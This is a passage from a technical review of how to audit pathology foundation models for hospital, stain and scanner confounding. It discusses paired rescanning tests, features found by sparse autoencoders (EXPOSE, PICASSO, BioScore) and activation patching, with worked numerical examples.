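| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.744 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.758 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.770 | 0.414 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.835 | 0.215 |

Judging embeddings by eye can be misleading. In a two-dimensional map, UNI's embeddings seemed unaffected by the scanner, but its predictions varied more than those of Phikon or H-optimus-0.

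The coefficient of variation can exaggerate scanner effects when the average score is close to zero. Scores of 1.9 and 2.1 give a coefficient of 0.05, while scores of 0.0 and 0.2, which are just as far apart, give a coefficient of 1. A few borderline specimens can therefore dominate the result. The coefficient also doesn't show whether the variation is large compared with the difference between mutated and unmutated tumours.

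Unlike these datasets, PANDA-PLUS-Bench, from December 2025, uses simulated changes instead of rescanned or restained tissue. Ebbert and Della Corte took 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, all from one Dutch hospital, and simulated changes such as altered stain, added noise and the removal of all colour. In their most useful test, they trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on seven models' embeddings of the unaltered patches to recognise benign tissue and the Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same biopsy, but 47% to 60% when the test biopsy was new. The biopsy could also be identified from the embeddings with 81% to 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%.

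Slides from a single hospital can therefore carry their own signatures. The experiment had nine patients with one biopsy each, so it can't separate the effects of a slide's processing from those of the patient's tissue. It still shows why an auditor should never put patches from one slide in both the training and the test set.

### The paired test

A paired test measures whether a probe's score depends more on the concept or on the processing. The auditor first trains the probe in the usual way and then leaves it unchanged. A pathologist marks regions with and without the concept in the paired dataset, and the probe scores every region in every version. The auditor calculates two quantities:

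concept gap = average score with the concept - average score without it, for one stain and scanner

processing shift = average change in a region's score when only the stain or scanner changes

Dividing the size of the shift by the concept gap gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the probe's scale. Suppose a probe for dense lymphocytes gives these scores:

| Region | Scanner 1, stain 1 | Scanner 2, stain 1 | Scanner 1, stain 2 |
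|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dense lymphocytes | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 2, dense lymphocytes | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 3, few lymphocytes | -0.9 | -1.5 | -3.3 |
| 4, few lymphocytes | -0.7 | -1.3 | -3.1 |

In the first column, the concept gap is 2.8 - (-0.8), or 3.6. Changing the scanner lowers the scores by an average of 0.6, a ratio of 0.17. Changing the stain lowers them by 2.2, a ratio of 0.61. The AUROC doesn't reflect these shifts because it is perfect in every column. But with a cut-off of 1, the probe detects both dense regions under the first stain and neither under the second.

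The ratio has no accepted cutoff. A value near 1 means that processing moves the score about as far as the concept does, so the concept's name describes the probe poorly. In the two-coordinate example, switching the hospital moved the score 1.7 times as far as switching the grade. If stain and scanner caused the whole difference between those hospitals, a paired test would give the same ratio.

Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, so the auditor should also average their absolute values. If all regions shift by the same amount, as they nearly do here, their ranking stays the same and a new cut-off for each scanner may be enough. No cut-off can correct the change in ranking that occurs when some regions rise while others fall.

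Some movement is unavoidable, so the test needs a baseline. For scanners, this could be a second scan on the same device or, as in the Stockholm data, on another device of the same model. For stains, it should be a neighbouring section with the same stain, because otherwise small differences between sections count as an effect of the stain. Confidence intervals should come from resampling patients or tissue samples, not tiles.

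The dense and sparse regions should come from the same slide where possible. If they come from different patients, the concept gap includes every other difference between those patients. For a mutation, which a pathologist can't outline, the auditor needs paired slides from many patients with and without the mutation, as in Carloni and colleagues' lung data. PLISM is no longer an independent test for a model that SPECTRA has fine-tuned on it. SPECTRA held back two scanners and three stains, but the tissue locations were the same as in training.

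### What stays the same when a slide is rescanned

A second scan starts from a finished slide, and a second stain starts from tissue that is already fixed and embedded in paraffin. Paired slides therefore share the surgery, the delay before fixation and the type of fixative, as well as the patient's age, ancestry and stage of disease. A probe that relies on any of these can have a ratio close to zero and still fail at another hospital.

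Two hospitals can estimate the size of the gap by exchanging tissue blocks. Suppose a probe scores high-grade tumours 2 points higher when they come from hospital A than from hospital B. Hospital A cuts, stains and scans new sections from B's blocks, and the scores for B's tumours rise by 0.6 points. The other 1.4 points must come from earlier handling, from the patients or from differences in how the two hospitals assign grades.

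Dividing fresh specimens before fixation and sending half to each laboratory would also test the effects of the fixative and the delay before fixation. Two patients never have the same tumour, so the auditor still has to rely on matching and blind regrading to account for patient differences.

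## Checking features found by sparse autoencoders

The probes described so far all require someone to choose a concept and label patches for it. If the labels are correlated with the hospital, the concept vector partly encodes the hospital too. A sparse autoencoder uses only the embeddings. It splits each one into a few components, called features, and people decide afterwards what each feature means.

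### From an embedding to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an embedding *z* into a much longer list of feature activations *c*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from that list. In PICASSO, a system that Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, the two steps are, leaving out constants,

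*c* = TopK(*W*_E·*z*)

*ẑ* = *W*_D·*c*

TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W*_E and *W*_D to bring the rebuilt embedding *ẑ* as close as possible to *z*. Like a concept vector, each column of *W*_D is a direction in embedding space, and *ẑ* is a sum of a few of these directions. Each PICASSO embedding has 1,280 numbers. PICASSO has 40,960 features, at most 30 of which are active for any patch.

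Other versions have no fixed limit but penalise the total activation. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, minimise

‖*ẑ* - *z*‖² + *λ*·(sum of the activations in *c*)

A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active. Penalising active features favours directions that contribute a lot to the embeddings of some patches and nothing to most others. These directions are often easier to interpret than the numbers in the original embedding, each of which responds to many unrelated things.

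Accurate reconstruction of embeddings doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder's features are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on CT and MRI embeddings, including embeddings from a network with random weights. Some of the autoencoders for the random network explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its embeddings, but classifiers using their features recognised anatomy with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.91 for classifiers using the original embeddings of trained networks.

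An audit of the features alone could miss a site signature in the variance they don't explain. PICASSO's 30 active features explain just over 80% of the variance, and a linear probe can find the site in directions that contribute little variance.

### How features get their names

To name a feature, researchers usually collect the patches that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Two pathologists did this for PICASSO, giving features names such as "dense lymphocytes". For subtler features, they also used an image generator that turns embeddings back into pictures of tissue. They raised one feature's activation step by step and watched how the picture changed.

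Pathologists tend to find a feature's top examples coherent. In *Histoscope*, a blinded study of colorectal tissue, two pathologists judged that 82% of the features they examined each showed a single thing. But examples that show a single kind of tissue can also share a stain. If a feature's top examples were all cribriform glands from one hospital, pathologists would probably name the feature after the glands, because they learn to look past differences in colour.

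Wesp and colleagues automated the naming of features. A model that handles images and text described each feature from its top examples, and a second run of the same model had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 features from one foundation model and 70 of 100 from another, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. Some descriptions referred to the type of scan or the imaging plane, so features can reflect how an image was made even though nobody labelled this. However, the naming model also saw each image's metadata, which may have supplied part of the description.

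An auditor can learn more from a feature's top examples by taking only one patch per patient and counting how many come from each hospital. If a hospital with 5% of the patients supplies half of the examples, the feature may partly reflect the hospital. A second set of examples, with equal numbers of patches from every hospital, would show whether the named pattern also appears in patches from the other hospitals.

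A feature's name also applies only to the training run that produced the feature. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations found different features when the random seed changed. Repeating the training shows whether a feature is stable, but a site signature could also recur in every run.

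### What the absence of labels prevents

A sparse autoencoder is not trained to predict labels, so a correlation between grade and hospital can't affect it the way it affects a probe. It may find one feature for high-grade tissue and another for a hospital's stain, and an auditor could then check them separately.

There is some evidence that sparsity makes explanations more accurate. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, explained classifiers using a bank of named tissue concepts. Their method recovered much of the known morphology when they allowed only a few concepts per explanation, but did no better than a random baseline when they allowed many.

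The training images come from particular hospitals, and properties that often occur together can end up in one feature. Suppose all feature directions have the same length, high-grade tissue adds 1 unit to the embedding along one direction, and hospital A's stain adds 1 unit along a perpendicular direction. Two separate features would describe a high-grade patch from A with a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them would describe it just as well with an activation of 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the combined feature if such patches are common. A limit on the number of active features has the same effect, because the combined feature counts as one feature instead of two.

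The top examples of the combined feature would all show high-grade tumour, so a pathologist would reasonably label the feature "high grade". The mistake would show up in high-grade patches from other hospitals, which would activate the feature less.

Stain is also hard to represent sparsely because it affects every patch from a hospital. A dedicated stain feature would have to be active in all of them, and only a few features can be active in each patch. The autoencoder may instead encode stain in how strongly many tissue features activate.

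Researchers can also reintroduce labels to name features more reliably. Zafeiriou and colleagues continued training their autoencoder on prostate tissue in which three pathologists per sample had outlined patterns such as cribriform glands, and this linked 69 of its 2,048 features to named patterns. Removing the features for a cancer pattern eliminated 49% to 98% of the grading network's predictions of that pattern, more than removing any of 20 random sets of equally active features. This is good evidence that the network uses the named features. But the labelled samples came from only three sources, so the labels could again introduce site effects. In a test on biopsies scanned on three devices, the named features contributed less on the Hamamatsu scans.

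### EXPOSE and the features that separate two scanners

Witte and colleagues tested whether removing scanner-related features makes a prediction more robust. Their main set has 8,141 small round samples of prostate tissue from a Hamburg hospital, scanned on an Aperio scanner. A second set has the same samples scanned on a 3DHistech scanner.

The group computed embeddings of 768 numbers with H0-mini and trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on both sets. They averaged each feature over a sample's patches and trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart. Features with large positive weights indicated the 3DHistech scanner, and those with large negative weights indicated the Aperio. The group then set the features with the highest weights to zero and trained a linear classifier on the Aperio scans to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

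They tested it on both scanners and on four new sets, all scanned on the Aperio. One contained tissue from another region of the prostate. The others contained sections that were unusually thin or thick, or that had spent ten times as long in haematoxylin and over seven times as long in eosin. The table gives the AUROC for predicting relapse:

| Test images | Original embedding | All sparse features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
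|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperio | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| 3DHistech | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Other prostate region | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin sections (1 micron) | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick sections (10 microns) | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

On the two familiar scanners, masking 256 features raised the average AUROC by 1.18 points (one point is 0.01) over the original embedding. But the sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.93 points without masking, so removing the scanner features added only 0.25 points, less than the variation between training runs. The test set has about 1,200 samples, which gives a single AUROC a standard error of at least 1.5 points, although comparing methods on the same samples cancels part of this error.

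On the four new sets, the unmasked sparse features scored an average of 0.54 points below the original embedding. Masking 3,500 of them raised the average to 0.75 points above it. Thin sections still scored nearly 2 points lower after masking. The group identified the scanner features from a single pair of devices, so it is not surprising that masking them did not correct for section thickness.

The gain on new sets is weak evidence that removing scanner information helps. Masking 1,024 features made the average worse than masking none, and the improvement became clear only when almost all the features were masked. The group appears to have chosen to mask 3,500 after seeing the results on these same sets, which would inflate the gain. They also didn't test how well relapse could be predicted after masking 3,500 random features. A classifier with only 340 features left might generalise better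 simply because it is less able to overfit.

The choice of features also raises doubt, because the group masked features from the highest weight downwards, leaving the 340 with the lowest weights. By the paper's own reasoning, these features most strongly indicate the Aperio, the scanner used for all four new sets. When the group instead masked the 3,500 features with the largest weights, positive or negative, the AUROC on the Aperio validation images fell from 0.715 to 0.688.

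Witte and colleagues also computed a variant of the robustness index, which rose as they masked scanner features. Masking random features changed it little until they had removed about 1,000. This shows that the selected features carried scanner information, but not that the predictions improved, because removing the features that best separate the scanners should bring the two sets of scans closer together.

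The most informative result for an auditor may be that the scanner features' strongest examples often showed similar or identical tissue regions in both scans, although some features also responded to the background. Suppose a feature for gland edges has an activation of 2.0 on the Aperio and 2.6 on the 3DHistech. The difference helps to identify the scanner, but masking the feature would also discard information about glands. Rescaling its activation for each scanner would preserve that information. Features useful for predicting relapse mostly had small weights in the scanner classifier, so information about relapse and information about the scanner were at least partly separate.

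### PICASSO and the planted tissue fold

Kim and colleagues trained PICASSO on Virchow2 embeddings of over 120 million patches from TCGA slides covering 32 cancer types. About 10,000 features were active in more than 0.1% of patches. They used these features to build an atlas of 14 cancers, in which related cancers have similar profiles. Colon and rectal cancers, for example, share features for glands with dead tissue inside.

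The atlas fits what pathologists know, but some of the features that distinguish cancers could reflect hospitals as well as biology, because many TCGA hospitals supplied only one cancer type. One recurring pattern in the atlas, "sheets of tumor cells with necrosis or tissue cracks", mixes disease with what may be damage from cutting.

The group also used PICASSO to examine a classifier for breast cancer in lymph nodes. Removing the five most influential features for each image changed the classifier's answer from tumour to normal in over 80% of 1,000 images. The top feature appeared to represent large tumour cells. The experiment shows that the classifier depends on a few features, but those features could still partly reflect the stain.

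A more direct test of shortcuts used tissue folds, which form when a section wrinkles on the glass. The group labelled 1,000 folded and 1,000 clean patches by hand and trained a sparse logistic regression to find features that distinguish them. They checked the candidates with the image generator and kept five. Setting the two dominant features to zero removed the fold from the generated image in more than 80 of 100 cases.

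They then trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds occurred with normal tissue, and tested it on data in which folds occurred with tumour. Its sensitivity, the share of tumour samples it detected, was 0.990 on validation data that kept the training pattern but 0.612 on the reversed data. Setting the five features for folds to zero during testing raised sensitivity on the reversed data to 0.950, without retraining the classifier. These figures are averages over ten splits of the data.

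This is a substantial recovery, but sensitivity only measures performance on tumour samples. The classifier could also have learned that tissue without folds is tumour, and would then misclassify clean normal tissue. Setting the fold features to zero can't correct those errors, because the features are already inactive in clean tissue. Specificity, the share of normal samples classified correctly, would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

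A fold is also much easier to remove than a hospital's stain. Most patches have no folds, and a person can see a fold, label it and find a similar patch without one. A hospital's stain is present in all its patches and varies by degree, and there is no obvious clean version to compare them with. If the stain mainly changes the strength of tissue features, as the scanner seemed to in EXPOSE, setting those features to zero removes tissue information too. The fold experiment therefore supports using sparse features against artefacts that someone has already identified, but provides little evidence about site signatures.

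### Does hobnailing mark *EGFR* mutations?

*EGFR* mutations help doctors decide which patients with lung adenocarcinoma should receive certain targeted drugs. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the mutation from TCGA slides and used PICASSO to find the most influential features. They report that the top two show hobnailing, in which tumour cells bulge into the opening of a gland, and call it a previously unrecognised biomarker of *EGFR* mutations.

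Across 530 TCGA patients, the correlation with mutation status was 0.189 for the first feature and 0.330 for the second, so they account for about 4% and 11% of the variation in mutation status. The reported p-values, 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, are for a single test of each feature. A strict correction for choosing among 10,000 commonly active features multiplies them by 10,000. This raises the first to 0.13, which is not significant, but leaves the second far below 0.001. The correction is probably too severe, because the group chose the features for their influence on the classifier, not directly for their correlation with the mutation. But the classifiers were trained on the same cohort, so the correlations are not independent confirmation.

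Even a tiny p-value cannot rule out that a feature correlates with a mutation only because both vary between hospitals. Suppose 100 of the 530 patients come from hospitals where 40% of tumours have the mutation, and the other 430 from hospitals where 8% do. Belonging to the first group then has a correlation of 0.36 with the mutation. If a stain feature had a correlation of 0.5 with that group and no relation to the mutation within either group, its correlation with the mutation would be about 0.18, close to PICASSO's first result. To reach the second result, 0.330, the feature would need a correlation of about 0.9 with the group. The second result is therefore harder to explain by site alone, at least with these invented numbers.

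The paper's methods describe splitting the data by patient, not by hospital, and include no site-only baseline. The correlations are also not adjusted for hospital, ancestry or smoking. In lung cancer, Howard and colleagues found that the frequency of *ALK* fusions varied between TCGA hospitals, and that the AUROC for predicting them fell below chance with preserved-site splits. An auditor would need to tabulate *EGFR* mutations by hospital and ancestry before deciding how serious the risk of confounding is here.

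The name is uncertain too. When the group increased the first feature in the image generator, hobnailing glands appeared together with the surrounding connective tissue. Increasing the second feature, which has the stronger correlation, produced elongated, dark, higher-grade cells. Nuclei also look darker in thicker sections, so differences in laboratory technique could contribute to this feature.

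The group compared both features with gene activity measured at 7,505 spots in lung tumours from two patients. The first feature correlated with genes involved in immune responses, such as *CXCR4* (0.45), and more weakly with *EGFR* (0.29). The second correlated with genes such as *ACE2* (0.41), which the group associates with the development of epithelial cells. If these correlations hold within each patient's slide, the hospital's stain is unlikely to explain them, because it is the same across the slide. However, *EGFR* activity is not the same as an *EGFR* mutation, and two patients are too few to compare mutated with unmutated tumours. The correlation with immune genes also suggests that "hobnailing" describes only part of the first feature.

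| Control | Result for the hobnailing claim |
|---|---|
| Different patients in the classifier's training and test sets | Passed |
| Relation to gene activity in tissue | Found in two patients |
| Strict correction for the number of features | Passed by the second feature only |
| Preserved-site splits or a site-only baseline | Not reported |
| Comparison within hospital, ancestry or smoking groups | Not reported |
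| Same tissue stained or scanned again | Not reported |
| Confirmation in patients outside TCGA | Not reported |

Kim and colleagues say that the biomarker needs validation in independent patients. They also cite a prospective study in which another pathology model accurately predicted *EGFR* mutations from routine slides. Tissue therefore probably contains a signal of these mutations, but this doesn't show that the signal is hobnailing.

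Some of the missing checks need no new slides. An auditor can compare mutated and unmutated tumours from the same TCGA hospital. A pathologist who doesn't know the mutation status could also count hobnail cells, which would test the biological claim without relying on the feature. A search of earlier pathology literature would also help, because the paper's only reference for hobnailing is a study from 2000 on lung cancer subtypes and their causes. An older report linking these cells to *EGFR* would weaken the claim of novelty but strengthen the case that the association is biological.

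### Comparing features with stains, scanners and genes

Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) at the company PathAI studied how features behave under different stains and scanners in *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*. They compared the standard stain with immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour a chosen protein. Only 8% of features appeared with both stains, while 47% appeared only with immunohistochemistry. These two stains differ far more than two laboratories' standard stains do, and the antibody stain reveals proteins that the standard one doesn't, so the 8% doesn't estimate how many features would carry over to another hospital.

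To check for scanner effects, the group examined five features that followed particular cell types. The scanner had almost no effect on them in the network's last layer. This is encouraging, but these features were chosen for their link to cells, so they may be unusually robust. The group also didn't scan the same slides on more than one scanner, so differences between the tissue samples could have hidden a scanner effect. The paired test from the previous section would show whether the scanner affects a given feature, using the feature's activation in place of the probe's score.

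Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, replace the human guess in naming with gene measurements. They use 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, for which a machine recorded the position of individual gene transcripts on the same section that was stained. Known marker genes then show where each of 52 cell types or states lies. For each of these cell identities, the benchmark, BioScore, finds the group of sparse features that follows it best:

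quality = correlation with the cell identity - 3 × impurity

Impurity measures how much the group also follows other cell identities, beyond what their shared locations would explain. A feature that responds to all immune cells therefore scores poorly as a T cell feature.

The eight pathology models scored 0.299 to 0.371 on average across five types of cell identity, while three models trained on everyday images scored 0.214 to 0.232. Changing the random seed barely affected this gap. The ranking was similar to the one from supervised probes (rank correlation 0.82), although the probes followed the cells more closely. Results varied widely between cell identities. Most pathology models had a group that followed the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, but none had a group that followed mast cells.

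Gene measurements are a better reference than a name based on a feature's top examples, because they don't depend on what a pathologist notices. But BioScore has no term for stain, scanner or site, and it pools patches from several sections before calculating the correlation. For 25 of the 52 cell identities, including ovarian carcinoma cells, the clear signal comes from a single section. A feature that responded to that section's stain would be active where the cells are and inactive in the other sections, so it could get part of its score without detecting the cells. Vilars and colleagues left these 25 out of their comparison with supervised probes, which need examples in at least two sections.

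Calculating the correlation separately within each section would remove this advantage, and the paper does so for a few examples. In one pancreatic section, the matched features from the Virchow model followed the scattered clusters of hormone-producing cells with a correlation of 0.67, which a stain applied evenly across the section could not produce.

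## Activation patching when the donor image comes from another hospital

A feature can follow tumour cells closely and still have no effect on a diagnosis. Activation patching tests for such an effect by copying activations from one image's run into another's. (The name has nothing to do with the patches into which software cuts a slide.)

### Copying one activation

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains activation patching with two sentences about landmarks. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers store an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, then run the Colosseum sentence again, putting the stored activation in place of the original one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the stored activation was enough to change it.

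In pathology, the recipient could be an image of normal tissue and the donor an image of tumour:

1. Run the recipient and record its tumour score.
2. Run the donor and store the activation at one chosen place in the network.
3. Run the recipient again with the donor's activation in that place.
4. Subtract the score in step 1 from the new score.

Suppose the recipient's score is -2.0, the donor's is 4.0 and the patched score is 1.0. The patch moved the score by 3.0, half the 6.0-point gap between the two images' scores, so researchers would report a recovery of 50%.

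Auditors usually patch only a small part of the network. Pathology foundation models such as UNI are vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares. They represent each square with a list of numbers called a token, add a summary token for the whole image, and update all the tokens layer by layer. An auditor can copy one token, or the output of one attention head, which moves information between tokens. Copying the entire final embedding reveals nothing about how the network works, because the classifier receives only that embedding and therefore returns the donor's score.

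Patching counts as stronger evidence than probing because it tests whether the model uses the information, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) and *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) both explain. But the result depends on the pair of inputs. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's caution that patching gives evidence about one particular set-up and doesn't fully explain a model's algorithm. The two sentences in the landmark example differ only in the landmark's name, whereas two tissue images from different hospitals differ in tissue, stain, scanner and patient, and the copied activation can carry all of these differences.

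### Four donors instead of one

The remedy is to vary tissue and site separately. The figures below are invented. The recipient is normal tissue from hospital A, and the auditor copies the same component from four donors:

| Donor | Change in tumour score |
|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital B | 3.0 |
| Tumour, hospital A | 1.2 |
| Normal tissue, hospital B | 1.8 |
| Another normal sample, hospital A | 0 |

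Normal tissue from B moves the score by 1.8 points, so the site accounts for 60% of the 3.0-point effect of tumour from B. Tumour accounts for the other 1.2 points. An auditor who used only the tumour from B would attribute all 3.0 points to tumour.

The two parts add up to the total because tissue and site don't interact in this example:

interaction = 3.0 - 1.2 - 1.8 + 0 = 0

If the tumour from B had moved the score by 4.0, the interaction would be 1.0. This could happen if the classifier responded more strongly to tumour under B's stain. The site would then account for 45% of the effect if measured with normal tissue (1.8/4.0) but 70% if measured with tumour (2.8/4.0), so the auditor should report the interaction separately.

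The score should be in log odds, because using probabilities can create a spurious interaction. If the recipient starts at -2.0, the four results in the table correspond to tumour probabilities of 0.73, 0.31, 0.45 and 0.12. The same calculation on these probabilities gives an interaction of 0.09, only because the same change in log odds changes a probability less near 0 and 1 than near 0.5.

In practice, each row would be an average over many donors and recipients, with confidence intervals from resampling patients. Normal donors from A will rarely leave the score exactly unchanged, and the spread of their effects shows how much change to expect from ordinary differences between patients. The auditor should also repeat the experiment with normal recipients from B. If the site effect is real, normal donors from A should lower these recipients' scores.

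The 1.8 points include the effects of every typical difference between the hospitals' normal samples, such as the patients' ages. Paired slides are the ideal donors for isolating the effects of stain and scanner, because the tissue stays the same. A difference between the hospitals' tumours would affect the interaction instead. For example, if B's tumours are more advanced, they may move the score further for that reason alone.

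Before patching anything, an auditor can simply compare the classifier's average scores for the four groups of images. Copying the whole embedding in the four-donor design amounts to the same comparison. The comparison shows whether the site affects the output at all, and patching can then help find where in the network it does.

### Close donors and distant donors

An auditor can copy an activation from a tumour image into the network as it processes a normal image, or do the reverse. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that these two experiments measure different things. The copied component interacts with the rest of the network, which still carries the recipient image's information, so its effect can depend on which image is the recipient.

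The group measures this dependence with four runs. The arithmetic is the same as in the donor example, with the component replacing tissue and the rest of the network replacing site. In language models, the ranking of components was almost identical in both directions of copying when the sentences differed only in one singular or plural word (rank correlation 0.996). On a task with less similar sentences, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

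They also prove that this interaction has an upper limit, which shrinks as the donor's and recipient's activations become more alike. The result should therefore depend less on the direction of copying when the donor comes from the recipient's own hospital. This conclusion extrapolates from language models, and the distances between tissue images may be larger or smaller than those between sentences.

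*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) uses two further controls in a study of everyday photographs. Thube copied activations from runs in which a model rejected a false statement about a picture into runs in which it accepted one. This corrected the answer in about 23% of cases for LLaVA. One control copied a run's own activation back into itself, which should change nothing, and the other used random donors. In CLIP, matching donors had a larger effect than random ones. In pathology, random donors drawn from all hospitals together would be a weak control for site, because they would again mix tissue and site differences.

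### Copying along a single direction

Copying a whole component transfers everything it encodes. To transfer only one concept, researchers copy along a direction *v*, which could be a concept vector:

new activation = recipient + (*v*·donor - *v*·recipient)·*v*

Here *v* has length 1, and the patch keeps the recipient's values in all directions perpendicular to *v*. Ideally, copying along the tumour direction would change the information about tumour without changing the information about stain.

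Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Their smallest example is a network with one input, *x*, and three neurons:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*

The network returns its input, and *h*₃ carries the signal. *h*₁ changes with the input but is disconnected from the output. *h*₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input.

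Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The researcher copies the donor's activation along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The two runs differ along this direction because the disconnected neuron, *h*₁, differs by 4. The patch splits this difference equally between *h*₁ and the dormant neuron, *h*₂, so the new activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's, even though *h*₃ never changed.

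Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives milk to someone, and the model has to name the recipient. It normally prefers "Mary". The researchers trained two directions to reverse this preference when the activation along them was copied from a sentence with the names in the other order. One was in an intermediate layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the other was in the model's main running state, to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means the other name led on average.

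| What the researchers copied | Intermediate layer | Main running state |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | -8% | 123.6% |

In the intermediate layer, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the main running state, all three patches had similar effects, as Makelov and colleagues expect when the model really uses a direction.

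### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction will often contain a disconnected part, because training doesn't force a network's activations to avoid disconnected directions.

They apply the removal test to *h*₃, the neuron that plainly carries the signal, and the test rejects this direction even though it should pass. Removing the direction's disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

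The 20% arises because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Copying along it after rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect. The same is true of the illusory direction, because this network's output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1) and both remaining vectors point along it. With or without rescaling, the test cannot single out the illusory direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the coordinates can make the illusory direction the faithful one.

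Wu and colleagues object to how the GPT-2 result was measured. Copying along the intermediate layer's direction reversed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch could remove about half of a lead, by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the log odds by half is important even if it rarely reverses the answer alone.

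Both groups therefore agree that the intermediate layer contributes little to the task in normal operation. They disagree about whether a direction that can change the answer under patching is an error of the method or a discovery about the network. An auditor usually wants to know what a classifier does with ordinary slides, so an effect that appears only under patching would mislead the auditor whichever group is right.

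### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, copying one direction had more effect than copying the whole activation that contains it, which is a warning sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) explains when this happens. If the network is roughly linear between the two activations, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

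In their two-dimensional example, the donor differs from the recipient by (1, 0) and the output rises along (1, 1). Copying the whole difference changes the output by 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between the two vectors changes it by 1.207, and copying only along the perpendicular direction changes it by -0.207. If the output instead rises along (0, 1), copying the whole difference has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern.

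Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the explanation on 90 tasks and 14 language models. They trained directions with distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until copying activations along it produces the desired answer. When the training rewarded ever more confident answers, copying along the learned direction just before the output had a larger effect than copying the whole activation there on almost all tasks. In one small model judging movie reviews, the effect was three times as large. Training the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, rather than to maximise its own effect, removed most of the excess.

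A larger effect from a learned direction is not stronger evidence that the direction isolates a concept. The researchers recommend comparing it with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, because copying involves no training and transfers only what the network computed.

### A concept vector that contains the site

A concept vector can produce the same problem without any training on the output. In the earlier two-coordinate example with a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the average high-grade and low-grade embeddings pointed along (1, 2.4), where the first number is grade and the second is site. Suppose an auditor rescales this vector to length 1 and uses it to examine a classifier trained on balanced data. The classifier's score is the grade coordinate, so it ignores site.

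The recipient is a low-grade slide from hospital B. Ignoring noise, the patches would change its score as follows:

| Donor | Copying along the concept vector | Copying the whole embedding |
|---|---|---|
| High grade, hospital A | 2.43 | 2 |
| High grade, hospital B | 0.30 | 2 |
| Low grade, hospital A | 2.13 | 0 |
| Low grade, hospital B | 0 | 0 |

The low-grade slide from A has the same grade as the recipient, and the classifier ignores the hospital. Copying the slide's activation along the concept vector still raises the score by 2.13, slightly more than a real change of grade would. The two slides differ in the site coordinate, which is disconnected from the score. The grade coordinate affects the score but is the same in both slides, so it corresponds to the dormant neuron. Because the concept vector has components along both coordinates, the patch turns the difference in site into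 a change in the grade coordinate.

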